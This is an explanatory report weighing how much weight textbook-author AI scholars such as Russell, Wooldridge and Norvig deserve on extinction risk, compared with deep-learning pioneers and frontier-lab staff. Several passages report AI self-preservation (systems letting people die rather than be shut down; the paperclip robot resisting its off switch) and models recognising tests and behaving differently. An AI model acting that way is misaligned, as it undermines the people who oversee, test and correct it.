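# How much weight senior generalist AI scholars' opinions on AI risk deserve

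## The textbook authors and what they have said about AI risk

Some of the scholars best known for their opinions on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) first became known for writing general accounts of the field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and warns that the race to build more capable systems could end in human extinction. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who has also written a textbook, thinks people overstate that danger. Both have worked on AI for more than thirty years, so they learned the subject well before the methods behind today's chatbots became dominant.

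Readers are likely to see Russell's opinion with his credential attached, as in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, and may see Wooldridge's the same week. Someone who has covered the whole field in one book clearly knows a great deal, but it is less clear that this knowledge extends to the dangers of systems built in a way that much of the book does not describe. The people who build those systems, researchers who specialise in their safety, and people with good forecasting records also have opinions, and any of them might be more credible on this subject.

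### Terms

In this report, a *senior generalist* is a long-established scholar known for covering the whole of AI, typically as the author of a broad textbook. Most trained in *classical AI*, the methods that dominated the field until about 2012, which include explicit logic, search, planning and models of probability. For example, to make a classical program find a route across a city, a programmer writes down the map, the allowed moves and the goal, and the program tries sequences of moves until one reaches the goal. If the route is wrong, the programmer can usually find the step that caused the error.

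*Deep learning* replaces most of this writing-down with training. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly runs data through the network and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand or can simply read it off the numbers afterwards. Chatbots are built on large language models, which are networks that assign a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and today's are products of deep learning.

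A *risk estimate*, often called p(doom), is a stated probability of an AI catastrophe. It means little without a specified outcome and date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes estimates with and without a date. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, but the article doesn't say by when. The two estimates sound alike, but one could be several times more alarming than the other, depending on the period Hinton had in mind.

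*Deference* means changing one's belief because of who holds a view rather than because of the reasons given for it. Suppose Russell argues that engineers do not understand how their systems work. A reader defers if they become more worried because a textbook author is worried, but not if they look into the argument and find it convincing. The *weight* of an opinion is how far it should move the reader's own probability estimate.

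### Who the authors are

A federal court that considered Russell's qualifications in 2026 said he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. The textbook came out in 1995. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley that works on AI safety and promotes systems that are "provably beneficial" to humanity. Russell is unusual among senior generalists because he is also an alignment specialist, meaning a researcher who studies whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Whatever authority his opinion on extinction has may come more from this second career than from the textbook.

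The textbook has reached more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to the podcast AI and You. Its other author, Peter Norvig, received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1986 and has worked mostly outside universities. He headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center, then led the group responsible for Google's core search algorithms and was the company's director of research. He is now a researcher at Google and a Distinguished Education Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

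Norvig studied natural language processing in graduate school. In *AGI Is Here*, a November 2025 podcast episode from Digital Disruption, he said that researchers around 1980 thought they had a reasonable grasp of syntax and word meanings. They assumed the hard part would be working out what happens in the mind of someone who understands a sentence. The developers of language models skipped that step. They started with something close to a blank slate and decided, as Norvig put it, to "push billions of words past it". The approach worked, and Norvig says he had not foreseen it.

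Wooldridge is the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Oxford and one of the founders of the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs with their own goals cooperate or compete. According to a profile by ACM, the main professional society for computing, his research draws on logic, computational complexity, game theory and agent-based modelling. You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Wooldridge* also lists "belief-desire-intention models", which describe a program in terms of beliefs, goals and commitments to act. His textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, covers this specialty rather than all of AI. His broader books, such as *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), are for general readers. "Textbook author" therefore fits him slightly less well than it fits Russell or Norvig, though as co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*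 he does have a view of the whole field.

The group also includes David Poole and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, and George Luger of the University of New Mexico, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence: Structures and Strategies for Complex Problem Solving*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute belongs too, although her *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* is written for general readers and is not a course text.

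Russell and Norvig both worked on probability and machine learning, and their textbook covers both at length. The label "symbolic", which people sometimes apply to this whole generation, therefore fits much of Wooldridge's work but not theirs. It comes from the branch of classical AI in which programs manipulate logical statements that humans wrote. Anyone who discounts the group's opinions on risk because "these people only know logic" is wrong about its two most famous members.

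### Russell

Russell's fullest recent statement comes from his pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying a promise to keep the organisation a non-profit, and Musk's lawyers engaged Russell as an expert witness. In an exchange printed by PC Gamer, a questioner asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. Russell called it "the right question" but did not give a percentage. He said he could not tell where the widely quoted figures came from. He said of the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 percent, "I don't know where he gets that from", beyond it being a best guess. He said the figures from Hinton, the deep-learning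 pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies were all in this range.

Russell offered a limit instead of an estimate. He argued that humanity would accept a risk comparable to the background risk from asteroids and the like, which he put at around 1 in 100 million per year, and nothing the experts say gives reason to think the actual risk is anywhere near that low. He attached no period to Acemoglu's 25 percent, but spreading it evenly over a century gives about 0.3 percent a year, nearly 300,000 times the limit. Even if Acemoglu's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be hundreds of times the limit.

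Russell's argument depends on the principle that whoever builds a possibly lethal technology must show that it is safe enough, and on the factual claim that nobody has shown this. It does not need an accurate risk estimate. He supported the factual claim by saying that "we don't understand how these systems work" and by citing what he called qualitative evidence that some systems would let people die before letting themselves be switched off. PC Gamer's writer supposes that he had experiments by Anthropic in mind. Russell's conclusion was mild in tone: making the systems more capable, given the present understanding of how to make them safe, "doesn't seem like a sensible move". The word "cooked" in the article's headline is the magazine's, not Russell's. A critic could accept the principle and still doubt that there is a danger of this kind to disprove, which is roughly where Wooldridge disagrees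 with him.

OpenAI tried to stop Russell from testifying in court. Its lawyers called him a "doomer" (The Decoder, *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*), although Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* that Russell was qualified to give opinions on the transformative power of AI, its risks and the incentives that drive it. OpenAI had objected that his opinion about incentives rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so". The judge disagreed, pointing to his experience in the field and the evidence he cited of massive private investment.

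The judge gave less credit to Russell's opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, and she excluded it. Russell had supported it with other people's probabilities of extinction, which Musk's side confirmed he did not adopt as his own, and the judge held that an expert may not serve as a conduit for what others have said. She also thought such unsupported figures could unfairly prejudice a jury. Her ruling decided only what a jury could hear and did not settle whether the risk is real. Still, it is a rare case of someone with no stake in the AI debate assessing a senior generalist's opinions one by one, and she gave his experience much more weight on how companies behave than on the chance of catastrophe.

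Russell testified at the trial in early May 2026. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, his role was to describe the pressures around AGI, not to assess OpenAI's own safety policies. He told the court that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, and that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he also named more familiar harms, including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. It also reports that the side that called him paid him $5,000 an hour. The fee can hardly explain his opinion, since three years earlier he had signed the extinction statement and an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

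Russell has been blunter outside court. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty". Bove reports that Russell believes the chief executives of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. In June he was still saying humanity is losing control of the technology, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

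### Wooldridge

Wooldridge's best-known remarks on extinction date from the end of 2023, when he was about to present the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures on British television. *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (Evans, 2023) quotes him as saying that "nobody has ever given me a plausible scenario" in which AI becomes an existential risk. He also said that anyone who looks at how ChatGPT works can see that it is not going to crawl out of the computer and take over. He had the chance to hear the opposite case, since Russell is among the contributors whom the Royal Institution thanks in *The Truth about AI 3/3* (2023), the lecture in that series on whether the future of AI is a dream or a nightmare.

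He returned to the subject in an interview published in March 2025 (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*). The conversation may be somewhat older, since Wooldridge speaks of the excitement over ChatGPT as "last year". He called it "deeply implausible" that machines will reach human intelligence, use it to make themselves smarter and spiral out of control. He acknowledged the opposing argument, as he understands it, that a low probability multiplied by an immense loss gives a risk that deserves attention. But he objects that the topic then takes over any discussion of AI and leaves no room for the harms that he thinks are real.

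Wooldridge expects those harms to include deaths. He gave Evans the example of a teenager with worrying symptoms who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot and gets bad advice. He said some providers will try to block such questions and others will not bother, and "people will die as a consequence". He also worried that models without safeguards would reach people who want to use them for harm. Wooldridge is therefore worried about AI even though he rejects one kind of catastrophe, because he expects smaller ones.

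By early 2026 the ones Wooldridge expected were no longer so small. On 18 February he gave the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize Lecture, an honour for science communication, titled "This is not the AI we were promised". The abstract, in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), contrasts the "remorselessly logical" AI of popular expectation with present systems, which cannot tell what is true, contradict themselves and cannot recognise the limits of their knowledge. According to his Oxford college's account, Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he built the talk on the distinction between language models, which work mainly by matching patterns across vast amounts of data, and what he calls "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem.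 He told the audience that he did not mean the lecture as a critique of AI, and called the new systems "quite marvellously weird".

Wooldridge concludes from this that the danger is an accident. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), published on 10 March, reports his prediction that the commercial rush to get products to market will cause a major disaster. His examples are a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He is also troubled that a failure on that scale could permanently damage public trust and derail the industry. Russell blames commercial pressure too, but he fears systems capable enough to overpower the people who made them, whereas Wooldridge expects a disaster that people survive, caused by AI failing at its job.

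### Norvig

The interviewer for Digital Disruption described Norvig as "gently optimistic", in contrast to Hinton's gloom, and Norvig accepted the description. "There's real dangers and I think bad things are going to happen," he said, but he expects the good to outweigh the bad. He gave no numerical estimate. He also said that some people see even more danger than Hinton does.

Most of the dangers he went on to name involve what people do with AI. He is somewhat worried about misinformation, but he thinks junk was already cheap to produce and the hard part is getting it to spread. He is more concerned that AI, like cheap drones, lets small groups do damage that once took an aircraft carrier, and he can imagine a future model making useful guesses about how to build a pathogen even where the published literature has no recipe. He also names income inequality. The remedies he suggests are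 company policies, perhaps certification for engineers who work on very powerful models, and independent testing like the testing that once reassured the public about electricity. He sits on an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, which did that earlier testing.

Norvig is quite definite that he does not expect a "hard takeoff", a scenario that bears directly on extinction. Some futurists describe one team's model doubling in ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and leaving everyone else behind. "I don't really believe that," he said. The leading groups have stayed roughly level so far, and he expects this to continue, with a few companies taking most of the market and none taking all of it. He also doesn't think AGI will arrive at a single moment. People got used to having the world's information in their pockets because it happened gradually, and he expects the same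 with AI.

Norvig expects parity among the leading companies, but six months later his co-author Russell testified in court that the first company to reach AGI would pull further and further ahead. Although Norvig and Wooldridge both disagree with Russell, they also disagree with each other about what current AI systems are. Norvig, with the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, has argued that AGI is in one sense already here, because models since about 2022 can do many things that their inventors never planned. Wooldridge sees failures of basic rationality in much the same systems.

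The three textbook authors disagree, so a reader who wants to defer to one has to choose which. The reader can't average their views, because none of the three gives his own probability of extinction in these statements. Any case for listening to one of them in particular has to rest on something besides his textbook.

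## The case for giving broad AI scholars extra weight

Although senior generalists disagree about AI risk, they share traits that might justify giving them extra weight as a group. They know the whole field and remember its earlier failures. Most of them don't sell models for a living, and writing a survey has forced them to understand other people's work. These traits are reasons to give their opinions some extra weight, though less than they first seem to justify.

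### Breadth

The kind of catastrophe Russell fears would require several things to go wrong together. A system would have to plan well, pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want, and overcome the people and programs that tried to stop it. Someone would also have to have deployed it where it could do harm. Few researchers specialise in more than one of the subjects involved. An engineer who trains language models, for example, may know little game theory. A generalist has at least had to think about how these subjects fit together.

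Russell and Norvig (2021) organise the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, around the idea of an agent, meaning anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts. This is a natural starting point for thinking about AI that pursues goals of its own. The book also covers search, planning, decisions involving several agents, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

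Russell and Norvig also cover risk, with a three-page section on the risks and benefits of AI in the introduction and a later chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety. More importantly, they changed how they define the aim of the field. They explain in the preface that in earlier editions the aim was to build systems that maximise expected utility. Such a system picks the action with the best average result according to an objective supplied by its human designers. In the new edition, the system may be unsure what people want, so it has to learn this and behave properly in the meantime.

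Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2020 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, illustrates the difference. Someone tells a robot to make paperclips, and it starts turning the owner's dog into paperclips. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A robot whose only objective is to make paperclips has a reason to resist, because it can't make any once it is off. But if its objective is to do what the owner wants, and it is unsure what that is, the lunge is evidence that it has made a mistake, so letting the owner switch it off serves its objective better. Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of a system that handles harder cases, such as an owner who values paperclips differently on weekdays and at weekends.

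Russell, then, has contributed his own ideas about goals as well as compiling other people's. But a new definition in a textbook does not change how companies train their models, and much of the book's breadth comes from other people. According to the preface, Ian Goodfellow, a deep learning researcher, wrote the chapter on that field. Jacob Devlin and Ming-Wei Chang wrote the chapter on deep learning for language, which covers the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Jitendra Malik and David Forsyth wrote about computer vision, and Anca Dragan about robotics. Judea Pearl wrote a shorter section on causation, and Vikash Mansinghka wrote one on programs that express probability models. The preface names no outside writer for search, logic, planning, reinforcement learning or ethics.

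Invited specialists wrote the two chapters of the textbook that come closest to describing a frontier model. Those chapters fill about 64 pages, against about 177 for the part on knowledge, reasoning and planning, and only 22% of the citations are to work published after 2010. It seems fair to read this as an admission that Russell and Norvig were not the best people to explain deep learning, and also as a sign that they knew whom to ask. They still had to fit the answers into a single account. Having written the textbook is good evidence that someone understands planning and goals, but fairly weak evidence that they understand how large networks behave.

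The chapter on multi-agent decisions also complicates the case, because Wooldridge wrote it. Russell and Norvig turned to a specialist for one of the subjects that are supposed to give generalists an advantage, and that specialist thinks extinction by AI is implausible.

### Memory

Russell and Norvig both finished their doctorates in 1986, when companies were spending heavily on expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. The market collapsed within a few years, and much of the funding for AI disappeared too. People who started their careers then have good reason to be suspicious when a company announces that its next product will change everything. Researchers who entered the field after 2012 have mostly seen methods improve.

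In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist in April 2023, the deep learning researcher David Krueger recalls that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he thinks the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant, but in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments they were dismissing.

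Krueger reports his own experience and offers no survey. But his experience bears directly on deference, because he had deferred to experienced AI researchers and came to believe that they had never properly considered the matter. Norvig fits this pattern in one respect, because he did not foresee the success of language models.

Russell is an exception, since he lived through the same disappointments but drew a different lesson. In *Human Compatible* he discusses a report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what its researchers took to be attacks. Russell and Krueger were both guessing at motives, but they independently described a profession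 whose history had made it defensive.

Alexander suggests, only half joking, that readers apply the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The rule would favour Russell over Wooldridge. It makes some sense, because showing that something is impossible requires ruling out every route to it, while showing that it is possible requires finding only one. But the rule addresses only whether superintelligent AI is possible. Whether and how soon such AI would cause a catastrophe are questions of probability, and the two or three booms a senior scholar has seen end badly are a small sample for estimating that probability.

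### Distance

Company staff have an obvious stake in how the public sees their products. Professors seem to have no such stake, but this needs to be checked for each professor.

Norvig works at Google, which makes frontier models, so his opinion doesn't deserve extra weight as an outsider's. His job doesn't make his optimism wrong, and it probably keeps him better informed than most professors.

Russell has no such post, but he directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which would have much less reason to exist if AI turned out to be easy to control. Presumably he founded it because he was already worried. Even so, someone who has built an institution around a concern has something to lose by changing their mind.

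Stuart Russell was a paid witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks* reports that he charged $5,000 an hour for up to 40 hours of preparation and $1,500 an hour after that. Russell expected about $235,000 in all, a fifth of his income for the year, and the payments came through Musk's family office. Jamaica Gleaner reports that the judge told the lawyers during the trial that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same business. Russell was therefore taking money from the owner of one AI company to testify against another. Musk lost in May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report. The fee did not create Russell's views, but it did give him a financial tie to the industry.

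Wooldridge, who works at Oxford, probably fits the description best. He may still have a subtler bias, because even academics with no product to sell have ideas to defend, often over decades. He has spent his career on logic and agents, and language models succeeded without much help from either. When he tells an audience that these models lack "algorithmic intelligence", he is praising the sort of AI he knows best. Russell's position also favours his own work, since he attributes the danger to badly specified objectives, the problem his research programme addresses.

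### Understanding other people's work

The argument from exposition is the most interesting of the four because it has a theory behind it, from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s people thought a good scientific training entitled someone to speak with authority in their own field, and often in others. Later sociologists discredited this attitude so thoroughly that they could no longer say what set experts apart from anyone else. Collins and Evans thought this was a practical problem as well as an academic one, because governments often have to make technical decisions before scientists agree.

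They begin their solution by distinguishing two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise*, as American Scientist (2008) summarises it, is enough skill and tacit knowledge to take a full part in an activity. The main example is the ability to perform experiments in a specialised science. In AI, it would include the ability to train a frontier model. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss a specialty competently without being able to contribute to it.

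Collins got the idea partly from his own experience. He began studying gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical conversations, although he was not a physicist. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project. The team had a 40-metre prototype and wanted to build instruments 4 kilometres long. Collins said they did not yet know enough about noise to do this with confidence, and Barish replied with arguments about the physics.

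Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I* that a community develops its technical language through practice, but an individual can learn it by spending enough time among people who speak it. Such a person cannot do the work, but for technical judgements their understanding "can be as good as practitioners' understanding". In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that no test involving language alone could distinguish this person from a practitioner. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They did not really believe it themselves in 2007, when they ran a series of imitation tests on blind people to find where it failed, and they were surprised that the tests did not show it failing.

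If they are right, the fact that neither Russell nor Wooldridge builds frontier models is not a strong objection to either of them. Assessing a risk takes judgement, and a person can acquire good technical judgement by talking to the people who do the work. Writing a survey of a whole field, with specialists contributing chapters and more than 600 people reading drafts, involves many such conversations.

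But the theory also sets conditions that a textbook author may not meet. Reading alone is not enough. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a summary of Collins and Evans's 2007 classification, places knowledge gained from the research literature below interactional expertise, because someone who only reads may not know what matters to the field. Conversation with practitioners also has to continue. Collins and Evans suggest that without it, a person's command of a technical language decays or becomes distorted. The textbook's fourth edition came out before ChatGPT, and companies now keep many of their methods to themselves, so a professor who understood deep learning well in 2021 could be badly out of date. Norvig, at Google, seems least likely to have this problem.

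Even Collins's argument with Barish is less encouraging than it looks, because Collins had based his side on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. An outsider who argues well may be repeating one insider's opinion, and a listener who counts both would then be counting the same opinion twice.

Collins and Evans also warn against "interactional expertise lite", which is their name for using the term to give someone's opinions authority without first establishing that the person has the expertise. "He wrote the textbook, so he must understand these systems" is an example. A proper test would be whether frontier practitioners could tell Russell or Wooldridge from a fellow practitioner in a long technical conversation, and nobody seems to have tried it.

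Even if they did pass, it wouldn't follow that they deserve *extra* weight. The critical essay *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins's category puts activists, critics and journalists on a level with some science administrators. Whether or not this is a flaw in the concept, it weakens the case for favoring generalists, because a journalist who has spent three years talking to engineers at AI companies might qualify more easily than a professor who has not. Interactional expertise is a reason to hear a generalist out, but not to rank them above everyone else who has it.

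### Are the generalists trespassing?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts who pass judgement on questions outside their field epistemic trespassers. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, starts with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Medical studies found no such effect. Ballantyne says an expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser judges those questions without the evidence, the skill, or both.

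Trespassing is easiest on what Ballantyne calls *hybridized* questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of human extinction by AI is at least as mixed, because it involves how networks learn, how agents plan, how companies and governments compete, and how well people can defend themselves. Nobody is an expert in all of this, so everyone who gives a confident answer is trespassing somewhere, including the engineers who build the models.

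Noah Smith, an economics blogger, objects that Ballantyne is telling people to stick to their own fields. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* he asks who gets to define the boundaries. That's a good question about AI risk, which belongs to no long-established discipline. But Ballantyne is more permissive than Smith suggests. He is happy for people to investigate questions outside their field, and he objects to confident answers only when the trespasser has none of three defences.

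The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Wooldridge comes close to this when he says that nobody has ever given him a plausible scenario for an existential catastrophe. He may be right, but Ballantyne points out that thinking another field worthless is much easier than reliably recognising that it is. Wooldridge would have to show that he has examined the best work on such scenarios.

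A trespasser can also claim that evidence from their own field settles the matter. Wooldridge made this kind of claim when he said that anyone who sees how ChatGPT works will know it is not going to take over. That was reasonable to say about the ChatGPT of 2023, but it is far from conclusive about later systems. Ballantyne would ask why well-informed people are still arguing if the evidence is so decisive.

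A trespasser who has no defence should learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or make narrower claims. Russell and Norvig worked with specialists when they invited Goodfellow and the others to write chapters. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, but only for people who know how and to whom they should defer. The list of contributors suggests that Russell and Norvig knew this when they were writing a book, but someone giving an interview or testifying can't hand part of the answer to a specialist. When Russell refused to put a percentage on the chance of extinction, he was keeping to a narrower claim, as Ballantyne recommends. His statement that nobody understands how these systems work goes further into other people's field, so a reader would want to know whether deep learning researchers agree.

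The remaining defence Ballantyne considers is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. This defence matters most for the generalists, but he is doubtful about it in general. Psychologists find that skills transfer well between similar situations and poorly between dissimilar ones. For example, children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper in school. A good record in one field doesn't prove good judgement in another, and people who lack the background knowledge often don't notice the gap.

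But skills do sometimes transfer. In an experiment published in 1941, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because water bends light. The experimenters had explained refraction to only one group. When they changed the depth of the target, that group needed fewer shots to hit it. Ballantyne adds that nobody could have counted on this advantage if the new task had used a liquid with different properties. Russell and Wooldridge learned their principles on programs whose goals and plans somebody had written down. This gives them a good claim to be heard on questions where those principles also apply to frontier models, and a much weaker claim where they don't.

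## The case for trusting those who build frontier models

Russell testified that nobody understands how today's AI systems work. He doesn't build frontier models, so a reader might want to check this with people who do. Some of them say something similar. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Readers who need the builders to confirm what Russell says might do better to ask the builders in the first place.

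### What insiders can see

Frontier practitioners, the people who build, train or test frontier models, know about a model long before the public does. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on 8 September 2026 that eleven days earlier it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Outsiders learned little more than that the training run existed. Staff can study such a model's abilities and failures for months while the company keeps it private.

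Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless not to take the insiders seriously, given what they see, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot validate their warnings. Insiders know more because their work is secret, and that secrecy also stops anyone else from checking what they say. To narrow this gap, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in October 2026 in an open letter calling for an international regulator and for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

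Practitioners also find out quickly when they are wrong. An engineer who expects a new mix of training data to improve a model's arithmetic can soon check this against test scores. A professor who says that extinction is implausible gets no such correction. However, the engineer's feedback is only useful if the tests are reliable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that models now know when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its good results are weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

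### The deep learning pioneers

Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun developed much of deep learning, but younger researchers train most of the models that now worry people. People often fail to distinguish these practitioners from the pioneers.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, asks how much the pioneers' opinions on AI risk should count. Its author had a friend who dismissed the arguments for AI risk until Hinton endorsed them that May. The author wanted to know whether one expert's opinion should have changed the friend's mind so much.

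The three pioneers had each worked on deep learning for 30 to 40 years, so their opinions deserve the weight given to any expert in the field. Researchers who build current models deserve more, because they know more about the details. The author counts only one major paper by any of the three in the preceding five years, Hinton's work on the SimCLR method.

The author also credits the pioneers with backing the right method. They chose neural networks when symbolic AI was dominant, and stayed with them through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. But the author gives them less credit for this because they may have been right for the wrong reason. Hinton reasoned that brains don't run on symbols, so AI should imitate brains. The author thinks networks probably succeed because they can represent each thing with many numbers at once, and that they resemble brains mostly in name.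 A commenter replied that the brain's abilities might depend on the same kind of representation. That seems a fair objection, since Hinton could have chosen well by copying the brain without knowing why it works.

Finally, the pioneers lose some credibility for failing to foresee how fast AI would progress in the few years before 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away. But almost nobody else foresaw the speed either, so the failure lowers the credibility of everyone who makes predictions about AI and leaves the pioneers' rank about the same. Lichtenberg concludes that there are no "real experts" here in the way that physicists were experts on the atomic bomb. The pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but any one expert deserves less than they would on most other subjects, so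 the friend had moved too far.

The author adds in the comments that Hinton became worried while working on a training method inspired by the brain, when he realised that backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers, was going to be better. Hinton therefore changed his mind for a technical reason that few people outside the field could have found themselves. His change of mind also means that he had been wrong about his own subject for most of his career.

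### Does backing the right method show judgement about its dangers?

According to a footnote in the essay, the same reasoning applies to scholars from other schools, so readers should give less weight to Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not, than to the pioneers. Pearl worked on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Mitchell worked on genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection. Neither method has come close to what deep learning can do. Readers who accept this argument should also give less weight to Wooldridge and many other senior generalists.

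The footnote is strongest on what networks will be able to do. People who bet on deep learning when it was unpopular saw something that most of their colleagues missed. Wooldridge's view that runaway self-improvement is "deeply implausible" is partly a judgement about capability, so the footnote counts somewhat against him.

The argument for trusting those who build frontier models relies on reading a scholar's choice of research topic as a forecast. Pearl may have studied probability because he found it important, without predicting that neural networks would fail. To show that Pearl or Mitchell has poor judgement about deep learning, a critic would need to find predictions of theirs that turned out wrong.

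The argument is much weaker for judgments about danger. Someone who bet on mobile phones in 1990 was right about the technology, but isn't necessarily a good judge of how phones affect teenagers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all backed the same method and succeeded with it. Yet Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement and LeCun did not (IT Brew, 2023), so a reader can't use their shared success to decide which of them to believe.

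Bengio's account of his own career supports the same conclusion. In Bengio (2026), *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he writes that for a long time he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the work unsafe. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. By then he had been right about the method for decades, and if anything, that success gave him a reason not to look at the danger.

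### What company staff said in September and October 2026

Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a pretraining researcher, so he worked on the first stage of training, when a network learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff haven't grasped what is at stake, and that Anthropic's staff have but keep racing because they expect any rival to behave worse.

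Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He had been at Anthropic for just four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Russell makes much the same argument about incentives without having worked at either company. Coxon adds first-hand knowledge of how the staff talk and what they believe.

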